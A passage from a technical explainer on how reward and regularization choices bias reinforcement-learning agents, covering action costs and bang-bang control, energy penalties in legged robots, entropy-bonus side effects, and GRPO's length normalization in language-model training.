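| Value of one unit of force, b | Best force, no cost | Best force, cost proportional to force | Best force, cost proportional to force squared |
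|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows why an agent with no action cost moves violently. It applies all the force available even when each unit brings almost no benefit. The table compares the three costs at the same b, but in a complete problem the prices, and therefore b, also change with the cost.

Without an action cost, the principle doesn't determine the force when b is exactly zero. If b passes through zero for an instant, the force switches from one extreme to the other. But b can also stay at zero for a while, which control theorists call a singular arc. Suppose a cart earns reward for being close to a mark. Once it is at rest on the mark, no push can improve its position, so b is zero and the best force is zero. A controller that can only push fully forwards or fully backwards has to alternate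 rapidly to stay near the mark, which engineers call chattering. With a cost of |a|, the force is likewise undetermined when b is exactly 1 or −1, but with a cost of a² there is always a single best force.

Chattering also occurs because digital controllers can change the force only at fixed intervals. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gives the example of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, that flies along the centre line of a narrow gate and may keep alternating between maximum and minimum thrust when a steady middle value would be enough. The paper proposes adding the midpoint as a third option for the controller.

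### Moving a mass by one metre

A one-kilogram mass at rest on a frictionless track has to move one metre and stop, using a force between −1 and 1 newton. *Time-optimal control*, a set of course notes, shows that in the fastest solution the force switches direction only when a function b crosses zero. Because b changes linearly with time, it crosses zero at most once, so the force switches at most once. The mass accelerates at full force for one second, then brakes at full force for one second, covering half a metre each time. The move takes 2 seconds, and its effort, measured as the integral of the squared force over time, is 2.

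If the mass has T seconds and should use as little effort as possible, the best force is also a straight line in time, as long as it stays within the limits (*Best Approximation Optimal Control for Infeasible Double Integrator and Douglas–Rachford Algorithm*, 2026). The force starts at 6/T² and falls steadily to −6/T², for an effort of 12/T³. With T = 4, the force never exceeds 0.375 newtons and the effort is 12/64, or about 0.19. Taking twice as long cuts the effort by more than 90%.

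If the cost is |a| instead, the best four-second plan is to push at full force for 0.27 seconds, coast, and brake at full force for another 0.27 seconds.

| Plan | Time | Total force, ignoring direction | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full force, then full brake | 2 s | 2 | 2 |
| Short push, coast, short brake | 4 s | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Force falling steadily from forward to reverse | 4 s | 0.75 | 0.19 |

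Designers rarely fix the duration and more often penalize both time and effort. If the penalty is 1 per second and λ per unit of effort, the total penalty is T + 12λ/T³, which is lowest when T⁴ = 36λ. For λ below 1, this solution would exceed the force limit, so the formula no longer holds. With λ = 1, the best duration is 2.45 seconds and the effort is 0.82. The agent takes 0.45 seconds longer than the minimum and uses 59% less effort.

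Because T depends on the fourth root of λ, doubling λ makes the move only 19% longer. In this example, a designer can therefore misjudge the action cost by a factor of two without much harm. If the designer leaves the cost out, the effort is 2, however much they would have given up to avoid it.

### What trained agents do

The derivation concerns the best possible controller, but before 2021 practitioners had often noticed that trained agents also pushed their motors to the limit. Seyde and colleagues investigated this on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. They chose eight tasks, six of which had no action cost, and used four quite different learning algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2).

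Agents of this kind usually have a Gaussian policy, which draws each action from a bell curve and can produce any force in the range. After training on several tasks, these policies mostly used forces at the extremes of the range, especially on Walker (a two-legged body), Quadruped (a four-legged one) and Finger (which spins an object). On a task with an action cost, where a cart must balance a pole that starts out hanging down, the agent swung the pole up at full force and then kept it upright with forces near zero. This matches the theory for a cost of a², in which the best force is large only when a push is worth a lot.

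Seyde and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian policy with one that could choose only the maximum or minimum value for each motor. It performed about as well on most tasks. One exception was the pole task with the action penalty, where the two-valued policy could not use small forces and kept being penalized for large ones even when the pole was already upright.

Better exploration might also explain why the two-valued policy did well. An agent that always pushes hard moves around more, so it may find rewards sooner, which could make up for a cruder final controller. To remove the effect of exploration, the researchers had two students copy a trained Gaussian agent, so neither had to discover the solution by trial and error. One student used a Gaussian policy and the other used only the two extreme values. The two-valued student did about as well as the Gaussian student on every task except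 Humanoid, so the teacher's intermediate forces mattered little on the other tasks.

These experiments don't rule out causes of extreme actions other than a missing action cost. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often trained agents used more than 95% of the permitted range. For a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze, the share was 0.7% with one learning method and 92.3% with another. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) attributes extreme actions to aggressive exploration, which can result from a high learning rate. Large updates push the network's output close to the limit, where it hardly responds to further learning and so tends to stay. Determining whether the reward or the learning method is responsible for extreme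 actions therefore requires changing one of them.

On Walker and Quadruped, Seyde and colleagues changed the reward to penalize the square of the action, the change from one action to the next, or both. The forces became smaller and smoother, as expected if the lack of a penalty had contributed to the extreme actions. But the new gaits were only slightly more robust to faulty sensors, and on Quadruped the agent scored lower on the original task.

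Action penalties also hindered exploration. The researchers made some tasks harder by giving reward only when the agent was already doing fairly well, then penalized the square of the action. Gaussian agents no longer solved these tasks and ended with returns near zero. Until an agent finds its first reward, the penalty is its only feedback, which it can best reduce by doing nothing.

The two-valued policy still solved the tasks because it had no way to reduce the penalty. Both −1 and 1 square to 1, so the penalty was 0.5 at every step. For this policy, the action penalty was in effect a step penalty, which is harmless in episodes of fixed length. A later method, *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026), builds on the success of two-valued policies by starting with two values per motor and adding intermediate ones where the agent's value estimates suggest they would help.

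### Energy penalties in walking robots

Real motors use electricity, heat up and wear out, so most of the recent work on action costs involves robots. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to follow speed commands over stairs, slopes and rough ground. One version was rewarded only for matching the commanded speed. The other also received a penalty proportional to mechanical power, the torque at each joint times the joint's speed. Both versions had the same limits on torque, joint speed and posture, and neither reward specified how to place the feet.

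The robot without the power penalty learned to bound, and the robot with it learned to trot, moving diagonally opposite legs together. Kordos and colleagues measured the cost of transport, the energy used divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance travelled. On flat ground, it averaged 1.18 for the bounding robot and 0.28 for the trotting one, over 12 training runs each. Bounding fits the definition of reward-induced bias because the task did not require it and a change in the reward removed it.

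The bounding robot was better than the trotting robot at crossing difficult terrain in simulation, reaching an average level of 3.72 compared with the trotting robot's 3.11. But when the policies were tested on a real robot, on a course with two platforms and a downhill ramp, the bounding policy failed all five attempts, while the trotting policy succeeded in four. This is probably because the bounding robot had no foot on the ground about a quarter of the time, which left little room for timing errors. When the researchers added a 20-millisecond delay to the simulation, the bounding robot's speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, while the trotting robot's rose only from 0.19 to 0.26.

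The limits on the motors were still necessary with an energy penalty. A robot trained with the penalty but without the limits learned movements that exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. It broke at least one limit in about 53% of time steps and had a cost of transport of 1.53, even higher than the bounding robot's.

The form of the energy penalty may also affect the gait. Kordos and colleagues' robot trotted at every speed, and they suggest this could be because they penalized energy per second rather than per metre. Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, used a fast policy to move the joints and a slower one to adjust the gait to minimize the cost of transport. Their robot paced at low speeds, moving both legs on one side together, and trotted at higher speeds. This fits the suggestion,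 but the two systems differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

Choosing the size of the penalty is harder for a walking robot than for a mass on a track. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a 70-centimetre humanoid, with energy penalties spanning three orders of magnitude. No setting gave a good balance between energy use and stability, because small penalties saved no energy and large ones made the robot so unstable that it often fell.

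Huang and colleagues instead gave the robot an energy budget, for example 60 joules for 24 seconds of walking at 0.1 metres per second. During training, the penalty for using energy adjusts automatically, rising when the robot exceeds the budget and falling when it stays within it. The trained robot used about 2.3 times less energy than one trained with an ordinary penalty. The designer still has to choose the budget, and each search for a suitable one took around four hours, but it is easier to judge whether 60 joules is reasonable than whether a penalty weight of 0.01 is.

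A motor that trembles slightly uses little effort but still wears out its gears, so researchers penalize changes in the action from one step to the next as well as effort. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this penalty to changes in the rate of change. It measures smoothness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because jerk is related to mechanical stress. Other methods leave the reward as it is and add a smoothness term to the learning objective. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) reports that one such method produced smooth, energy-efficient control on a real robot.

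### A time reward and an energy reward in the same flow

Charging only for effort can be as harmful as not charging for it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to traverse convective flows at moderate to high Rayleigh numbers*, compared the two extremes in a simulated layer of fluid, heated from below and cooled from above. Warm fluid rises and cold fluid sinks, which can form large rotating rolls. A particle 20 micrometres wide, able to propel itself, has to travel sideways by four times the height of the layer within 30 units of time. The agent senses the particle's position and speed and the flow around it, then chooses the strength and direction of the thrust. The reward at each decision is

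(R·V − Q·‖a‖)/(R + Q),

where V is the particle's speed towards the target, ‖a‖ is the strength of the thrust, and R and Q are weights chosen by the researchers.

With Q = 0, the objective depends only on progress. The particle cut across the boundaries between rolls, used rising and sinking plumes to help it move, and reached the target. When Xu and colleagues raised the thrust limit from 2.5 to 10 times gravity, the path mostly became straighter. When they instead set R = 0, so that the objective depended only on thrust, the particle circled inside a single roll and never reached the target, even with the higher limit.

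The energy-only reward has no term for the target, so the agent gets the highest possible return, zero, by not using any thrust. Without thrust, the particle drifts with the fluid, and the flow carries it in a circle.

The time-only reward is the agent's speed towards the target. Without discounting, this adds up over a run to the distance covered, which is the same for every successful run. A fast crossing and a slow one would therefore earn the same total reward, as long as both finished within the time limit, so the agent's preference for speed must come from the discount factor.

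Between the extremes, success depended on both the ratio R/Q and the flow. With R/Q = 10, about 70% of particles reached the target when the Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly heating drives the flow, was 10⁹. At 10¹⁰, where the flow is more turbulent, about 10% did. An energy penalty that works tolerably in one flow can thus keep the agent from reaching the target in another. Xu and colleagues used a ratio of 5,000 for their main experiments, which leaves almost no penalty for thrust.

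Even with almost no penalty for thrust, the agent did not waste much energy. Xu and colleagues compared it with a controller that headed straight for the target and took the same total time. The trained agent used about 45% as much energy in the calmest flow and 17% as much in the most turbulent, because going with the currents saved both time and energy. When saving energy meant taking longer, the agent favored speed. At a Rayleigh number of 10⁸, a simple hand-written rule that sometimes switched off the thrust in adverse currents could use less energy than the agent, but it took longer.

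### When full force is the right choice

One objection is that extreme actions are not a problem if effort has no penalty. In most of the Control Suite tasks, simulated motors do not heat up or wear out, and the score does not depend on effort. An agent that took smaller actions there could only lose reward, so bang-bang control is the correct solution and calling it a bias would be a mistake.

The objection is right about those tasks, and full force can even be part of a demanding skill. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) examined a task in which the best controller switches between the extremes. A standard agent already used forces up to about 97% of the limit. Changing the algorithm to push actions closer to the limit lowered the agent's return in a simple test problem, because the hard part was switching at the right moment and the change encouraged the agent to stay at the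 extreme.

The same trajectory can be a bias for one designer and not for another, because their intended tasks differ. The two-second plan for the one-metre move is ideal for an emergency shutter that has to close as fast as possible, but in a lift it would jolt the passengers halfway through every trip. A reward that penalises only time makes this plan optimal in both cases, but only the lift's designer has left out a penalty that the task needs.

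Designers may not realize they have an action cost until they see the alternatives. In the one-metre example, a designer who would accept another 0.45 seconds to save 59% of the effort has an action cost, even if the reward omits it. That cost can also reflect concerns other than the price of electricity. An owner of the Go2 robot who never thought about energy would still care that the bounding policy failed all five attempts on the course with the ramp.

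## What does an entropy bonus do when it values every action alike?

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find a better one, so many learning algorithms pay it to choose partly at random. The entropy-regularized objective adds this payment to the reward at every step:

E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(·|sₜ)))].

The entropy H is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and ln n if it chooses among n actions with equal probability. The temperature α sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth. A useful action adds no more to H than an equally probable useless one.

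Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, including all later bonuses. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), and the state has the soft value

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α).

When α is close to 0, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and the soft value is close to the highest Q. When α is larger, the agent spreads its choices more widely, and every available action, even a poor one, adds to the value of the state.

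### Eight buttons that do nothing

Suppose that the reward is zero everywhere and that a room contains n buttons, none of which does anything. The agent has to press one at each step, and it stays in the room whichever it presses. Every button then has Q = γV, so

V = α ln(n · exp(γV/α)) = α ln n + γV.

Each step in the room is therefore worth α ln n. With eight buttons and α = 0.2, this is 0.2 × ln 8, or about 0.42 per step. A room with one button earns no bonus, because ln 1 = 0. The agent would prefer the room with eight buttons that do nothing even if the single button gave a reward of 0.4 at every press. Doubling the number of copies adds α ln 2 per step, so a programmer who lists every action twice in one part of the environment makes that part more attractive.

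*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) proposes this preference as a theory of why animals move and explore. Its agents receive no reward and maximize only the entropy of their future paths. In one test, an agent moved around four rooms with food in one corner of each. Each step used one unit of energy, and an agent without energy could not move. The entropy-seeking agent visited all four rooms, but when its energy was low it headed for food with little or no randomness. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, and one that moved purely at random died before it had seen much of the space.

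A bonus for random choice can lead to purposeful behaviour. An agent without energy has only one action left, so it can earn no more entropy. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), a follow-up, explains in the same way why such agents avoid terminal states.

### A hidden reward for every step

The bonus normally stops when an episode ends, so it can cause survival bias in the same way as a positive step reward. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows this on a chain of five positions. Each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the right-hand end, which ends the episode. An action is a number between −1 and 1. The agent moves right if the number is at least 0.8 and left otherwise.

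A policy that picks numbers uniformly from this range has an entropy of ln 2, so with α = 0.2 the bonus is about 0.14 per step. After the step penalty of 0.05, the agent gains 0.09 for every step it delays the ending. Yu and colleagues trained the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), the best-known algorithm with an entropy bonus. The agent made hardly any progress with α fixed. When α was adjusted automatically during training, the agent eventually succeeded every time but needed more experience. The problem disappeared when they removed the ending from the chain, as it does for any constant step reward.

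In a more natural task, a two-legged robot earns up to 300 for walking to a distant point and loses 100 if it falls. Partway through training, the robot learned to do the splits and hold that position until the time limit of 1,600 steps, collecting the entropy bonus. It took a long time to unlearn this, even after α, the weight on the bonus, had become very small.

For continuous actions, the bonus can also be negative. A uniform choice from a range of width w has an entropy of ln w, which is below zero when w is less than 1. If the chain's actions were scaled to run from −0.25 to 0.25, the same random policy would receive a bonus of 0.2 × ln 0.5, or about −0.14, per step. A change of units can therefore turn survival bias into termination bias. Yu and colleagues note that negative entropy can make an agent end its task too early.

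### Two actions with one destination

Copies of an action also affect where an agent goes from a given state. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) gives an example in which an agent has three actions. Two lead to the same next state, and the third leads to a different one. Entropy is highest when each action has a probability of one third, so maximizing it makes the agent go to the first state twice as often as the second.

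Baram and colleagues propose rewarding the entropy of the next state instead, which they call transition entropy. Each action's share of this bonus is the sum of two terms:

H(s′|s, a) + KL(P(·|s, a) ‖ P(·|s, π)).

The first term, the model entropy, is the randomness of the environment after the action. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the action's outcomes with the average outcomes under the agent's policy. Baram and colleagues call it the action redundancy term, although a redundant action gets a low score. They keep only this term, because an agent rewarded for model entropy would seek out places where it has little control.

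If each action has only one possible outcome, the corrected bonus is −ln(π(a|s) + η), where η is the total probability of the other actions with the same outcome. When all three actions in the example have a probability of one third, the ordinary bonus is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for each. The corrected bonus is still 1.10 for the third action but only −ln(2/3) ≈ 0.41 for the first two, because it counts these duplicates as one action. The agent therefore chooses the third action more often, until its probability reaches one half and the bonus is 0.69 for all three.

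The correction requires identifying which actions are copies of each other. Baram and colleagues train a network to predict, from two successive states, which action the agent took. Two actions are redundant if both are plausible answers for the same pair of states. Predicting the action is usually easier than predicting the next state.

They tested the method in a grid of four rooms, where the agent started in the bottom right corner and a goal worth 1 was in the top left. The agent had one action each for up, down and left, but n copies of the action for right. With 35 copies, an agent that chooses uniformly among its actions moves right 92% of the time. As n grew, standard SAC stayed near that corner and failed to reach the goal within the 100-step limit, while the corrected version reached it.

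Under the formula for the best policy, the agent is more likely to move left than right only if the Q of moving left exceeds that of each of the n right-hand copies by more than α ln n. For α = 0.2 and n = 35, this threshold is 0.71, which is most of what the goal is worth.

On simulated robots, the correction clearly helped when the robot earned a reward only after covering some distance, but made little difference when it earned a reward for every bit of progress. Copies probably matter most when an agent depends on random movement to find its first reward.

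### When the right action is a narrow one

An entropy bonus can also steer an agent away from situations that demand precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which every action is a number between −1 and 1. In the first state, a negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

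Without an entropy bonus, the agent should go to the good state and choose a number close to zero. The soft value leads to a different choice because it also depends on how wide a range of numbers produces each reward. The outcome worth −20 adds almost nothing to the sum, so the values are as follows.

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | 1 | −1 |
| Width of the range that earns it | 0.2 | 2 |
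| Soft value with α = 1 | ln 0.2 + 1 ≈ −0.61 | ln 2 − 1 ≈ −0.31 |
| Soft value with α = 0.2 | 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 1 ≈ 0.68 | 0.2 × ln 2 − 1 ≈ −0.86 |

With α = 1, the bad state has the higher soft value. A policy that follows the formula exactly, with γ = 0.99, goes there about 57% of the time. SAC draws its actions from a bell curve, which can't closely match that split between the two sides. In the experiment, the curve settled in the middle of the wrong side. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned the right choice.

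The general rule is similar to the one for the eight buttons. If the successful range is k times narrower than the alternative, the agent loses α ln k in soft value. Here k is 10, so the loss at α = 1 is 2.30, which exceeds the reward difference of 2. The agent chooses correctly more than half the time only if α is below 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. The loss grows with the number of motors. If four motors each need a tenth of their range, k is 10,000, and the loss is 1.84 even at α = 0.2.

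Zhang and colleagues prove that a designer can add such traps at any state in any environment with continuous actions. The trap consists of intermediate states that leave the ordinary optimal policy unchanged but make the best policy under the entropy bonus choose actions at the original state in any proportions the designer wants. At each inserted state, some actions continue to the original destination and the rest lead to a dead end. The designer sets the inserted state's soft value by adjusting the width of each range of actions and the reward at the dead end. Doing this at every state can make the best policy under the entropy bonus as bad as the worst policy in the original environment.

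The theorem shows that the effect persists after learning has converged, because the misleading policy is the optimum of the entropy-regularized objective. It doesn't establish how common these traps are.

### A vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens in realistic tasks by comparing SAC at α = 0.2 with PPO in several simulations, using five random seeds. SAC did worse on three tasks that require precise control: keeping a fast vehicle on a curved path, flying a quadrotor along a line, and making a small four-legged robot walk. SAC learned the quadrotor task well when the simulation fixed two of the four rotors, but SAC failed when it had to control all four. PPO could learn the four-rotor version.

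To examine individual decisions, they trained a second set of value estimates alongside SAC's usual ones, using the same data but no entropy term. When the vehicle was about to leave its path in one situation, the estimates with entropy favoured an action that took it further off. The estimates without entropy were high only for a small region of actions that braked and steered the vehicle back, which is what PPO had learned to do.

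SAC and PPO differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone can't show that entropy was responsible. A modified SAC provides better evidence. It switched to the plain estimates wherever the two sets of estimates disagreed strongly, which corrected most of the bad behaviour on the vehicle and the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend it as a practical algorithm, because measuring the disagreement is unrealistic when there are many actions.

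Other causes can make SAC fall behind. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought SAC up to PPO's level on seven simulated legged robots without changing the reward functions. Among other things, they based the action limits on the robots' joints and stopped treating running out of time as a failure. But they also started the temperature α at 0.001, so their success doesn't show that 0.2 is harmless.

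### What the bonus is good for

The same pull away from the currently best action can keep an agent from settling on a poor solution. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a wall stands between the agent and its goal. Moving straight ahead brings an immediate reward for getting closer, and PPO got stuck in front of the wall, while SAC went round it. SAC also did better on Hopper and on Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing upright. At one point in training, SAC's hopping robot leaned forward, which was risky, although its value estimates without the entropy bonus were higher for a more stable pose. The lean led to higher rewards later.

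Entropy bonuses also work in demanding applications. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two humanoid robots to walk over rough ground while the simulation pushed them. Their version of SAC took 15 minutes on a single graphics card, much less time than PPO. On several tasks it also slightly outperformed a similar algorithm with no entropy bonus, which they tentatively attributed to better exploration. They too started α at 0.001, and found that adjusting it automatically worked better than any fixed value they tried.

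Researchers have also credited the bonus with making policies robust, since an agent that practises acting randomly has to cope with mistakes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the bonus gives the problem a single optimal policy. It can also make separate training runs behave more alike. Sabatini and colleagues attribute SAC's advantage over PPO on humanoids to entropy, but say it is still an open question when entropy helps and when it hurts.

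### Lowering or moving the bonus

The simplest remedy is to lower the temperature. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) derives a bound on how far the learned values can end up from the true ones. The part of the bound that never goes away is γα ln|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions and α is the lowest temperature the algorithm allows. For eight actions and γ = 0.99, this is about 41 at α = 0.2 but only 0.2 at α = 0.001.

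A low temperature also means less exploration. Most versions of SAC therefore start with a high temperature α and adjust it until the average entropy reaches a target, but the agent may learn bad behavior before α falls. Zhang and colleagues found that automatic adjustment helped on some of their precise tasks, though not enough to match PPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in language models, a bonus of constant size either failed to prevent entropy collapse or made the model produce noise.

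SAC uses entropy twice, once when it estimates how good future states are and once when it updates the policy in the current state. Yu and colleagues' variant, SACLite, keeps α and drops the first use, so the agent still acts randomly but no longer values a state for the randomness it will allow later. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an exact policy of this kind chooses the good state about 88% of the time at α = 1, up from 43%.

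SACLite performed about as well as SAC or better on most of the tasks that Yu and colleagues tried. It was much better at pushing and lifting objects with a robot arm, and about equal on four standard walking and running tasks. When they tested robustness by adding an obstacle to a navigation task after training, SACLite averaged 9.68 and SAC 9.46, so the robustness benefit on this task didn't depend on rewarding future entropy. But SACLite still gives 35 copies of an action 35 times the weight of a single copy.

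Baram and colleagues measure entropy over next states, which removes the advantage of having several actions with the same result. This would also solve Zhang and colleagues' example, where all actions in the bad state have the same result. Those actions would count as one, and the soft values at α = 1 would be about 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad. On a real robot, however, slightly different forces lead to slightly different positions, so few actions have exactly the same result.

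### Choosing what counts as ordinary behaviour

Another remedy is to pay the agent for staying close to a reference policy π₀ instead of for being random. The reward becomes

r(s, a) − α · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s)),

and the best policy chooses actions in proportion to π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α). *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the ordinary entropy bonus as the special case in which the reference is uniform, giving every action the same probability.

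An entropy bonus differs slightly from a penalty for leaving a uniform reference policy, which equals α(ln|A| − H), where |A| is the number of available actions and H is the policy's entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the ln|A| term removes the preference for states with many actions. In the room with eight buttons, a random agent incurs a penalty of α(ln 8 − ln 8) = 0 per step.

If every state has the same number of actions, the extra term is a constant and acts like a step reward. When the number of actions is finite, the entropy bonus is never negative and the KL term never adds to the reward, so switching from the entropy bonus to the KL term may replace survival bias with termination bias.

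A uniform reference also doesn't correct for copies within a state or for narrow targets. In the four rooms, where 35 of the 38 actions move right, it still gives moving right a probability of 35/38. In Zhang and colleagues' example, it lowers both soft values by ln 2, to −1.30 and −1.00, so the bad state still has the higher value.

An informed reference distribution uses knowledge about the actions. For the four rooms, it could give each direction a probability of one quarter and divide the quarter for "right" among that action's 35 copies. For the other example, it could put half its probability on the numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. The good state would then be worth 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31 and the bad one −1.

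But someone has to supply that knowledge. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023) point out in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* that using a reference policy is equivalent to adding α ln π₀(a|s) to the reward. At α = 0.2, the informed reference for the four rooms subtracts 0.28 from the reward for moving left and 0.99 for each copy of moving right. The difference of 0.71 exactly cancels the advantage of having 35 copies. A reference policy therefore acts as a penalty on actions, and the penalty is infinite if it gives a useful action zero probability. A common choice of reference is the policy the agent learned previously, which requires no guesswork.

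### Mixing action entropy and state entropy

A designer may care more about where an agent goes than about how varied its actions are. Grytskyy and colleagues give the two separate weights in the reward

r(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s),

where p(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s. The first bonus pays for unusual actions and the second for unusual places. When the weights are equal, the sum is the entropy of states and actions taken together, an identity that *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives.

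They work out the consequences in a small environment with two outer states and n inner ones. From an outer state, the agent can go to the other outer state or to any inner state. From an inner state, it can only go to one of the two outer states. The entropy bonus is the only reward. For n = 10, the best policies are as follows.

| Weights | Chance of going from one outer state straight to the other | Time in the two outer states |
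|---|---|---|
| Action entropy only | 20% | 56% |
| Both equally | 9% | 52% |
| State entropy only | 0% | 50% |

From an outer state, a uniform policy would choose each of the eleven moves 9% of the time. An agent rewarded only for action entropy chooses the other outer state more often than that, because it will have eleven actions there and only two in an inner state. When action and state entropy are weighted equally, the policy is uniform. An agent rewarded only for state entropy avoids moving directly between the outer states, since it already has to pass through one of them on every second step.

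Grytskyy and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated room with a narrow corridor. An agent could take nine actions in the middle of the room but only three in the middle of the corridor. An agent with a high α spent almost all its time in the room, while one with a high β divided its time more evenly between the room and the corridor.

"State entropy" can also mean the randomness of the state that follows an action, the model entropy that Baram and colleagues leave out. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues include it as an optional bonus. They made one of their four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever action it took. Agents with a larger weight on this bonus were more attracted to the noisy room, but the discount factor could reverse the attraction, because an agent that cannot control its movements may fail to reach food.

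A bonus for spreading visits evenly across states raises the same issue as the eight buttons. It treats every state alike, so its effect depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the designer cut each cell of the corridor into four, an agent with a high β would have a reason to spend more time there, even though the corridor's length would not change.

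## What happens when every token of an answer gets equal credit?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the model is trained by reinforcement learning, each token counts as an action. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this as a Markov decision process in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and each action adds a token to the answer. The episode ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. For an agent that operates a computer, an action can also be a whole tool call, such as a click or a command.

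On a mathematics question, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The model may write thousands of tokens and receive one number for all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) call the intermediate tokens "reward-equivalent" in *Exploration vs Exploitation*.

### One score for the whole answer

A popular way to learn from such scores is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and an answer with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

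Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and two are correct. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. The formula contains no index for a token's position, so every token in an answer gets equal credit, even a slip that the model later corrected.

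Equal credit is imprecise, but it does not by itself favour any habit. Suppose a model starts half its answers with "Okay", and the word has no effect on whether they are correct. Over many groups, the increases in the word's probability from correct answers and the decreases from wrong ones cancel out. Liu, Chen and colleagues derive that, in general, the average update follows the expected reward. Their derivation requires every token to have the same weight, regardless of the answer's length.

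### Dividing by the length of the answer

GRPO's original formula breaks this requirement because it averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over the answers. Each token in an answer of length Lᵢ therefore has weight Aᵢ/Lᵢ.

| Answer | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (advantage 1) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Wrong (advantage −1) | −0.01 | −0.001 |

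Giving every token the weight Aᵢ/Lᵢ is the same as giving the whole answer a score of Aᵢ/Lᵢ, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. A wrong answer gets a score of −0.01 if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000, even though its token weights add up to −1 in both cases. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it encourages short correct answers more than long ones, although the reward function ignores length.

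The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero, whose answers grew longer throughout training. Soon after, Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that the learning rule could be responsible for part of this growth, which many people had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

They also objected to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The division doubles the size of the update if four of eight answers are correct, and roughly triples it if only one is.

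Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the standard deviation and replaces the answer's length with a constant. They compared the two rules on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using questions from a mathematics data set. Under both rules, answers grew longer as the reward rose, but only with GRPO did they keep growing after the reward had nearly levelled off. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test questions substantially shorter, without loss of accuracy.

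A larger model with 7 billion parameters, trained with Dr. GRPO, solved 43.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, up from 16.7% before training. This was a record for its size in March 2025, but it is little evidence of the correction's effect because there was no matching model trained with ordinary GRPO.

R1-Zero's answers are also weak evidence for the length effect. Its wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its correct ones 4,965, but the model DeepSeek started from averaged 1,039 and 621. Wrong answers were therefore about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

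Dividing by length is older than GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's published formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers kept the practice from pretraining, where every text fills a window of fixed length, so the divisor is constant.

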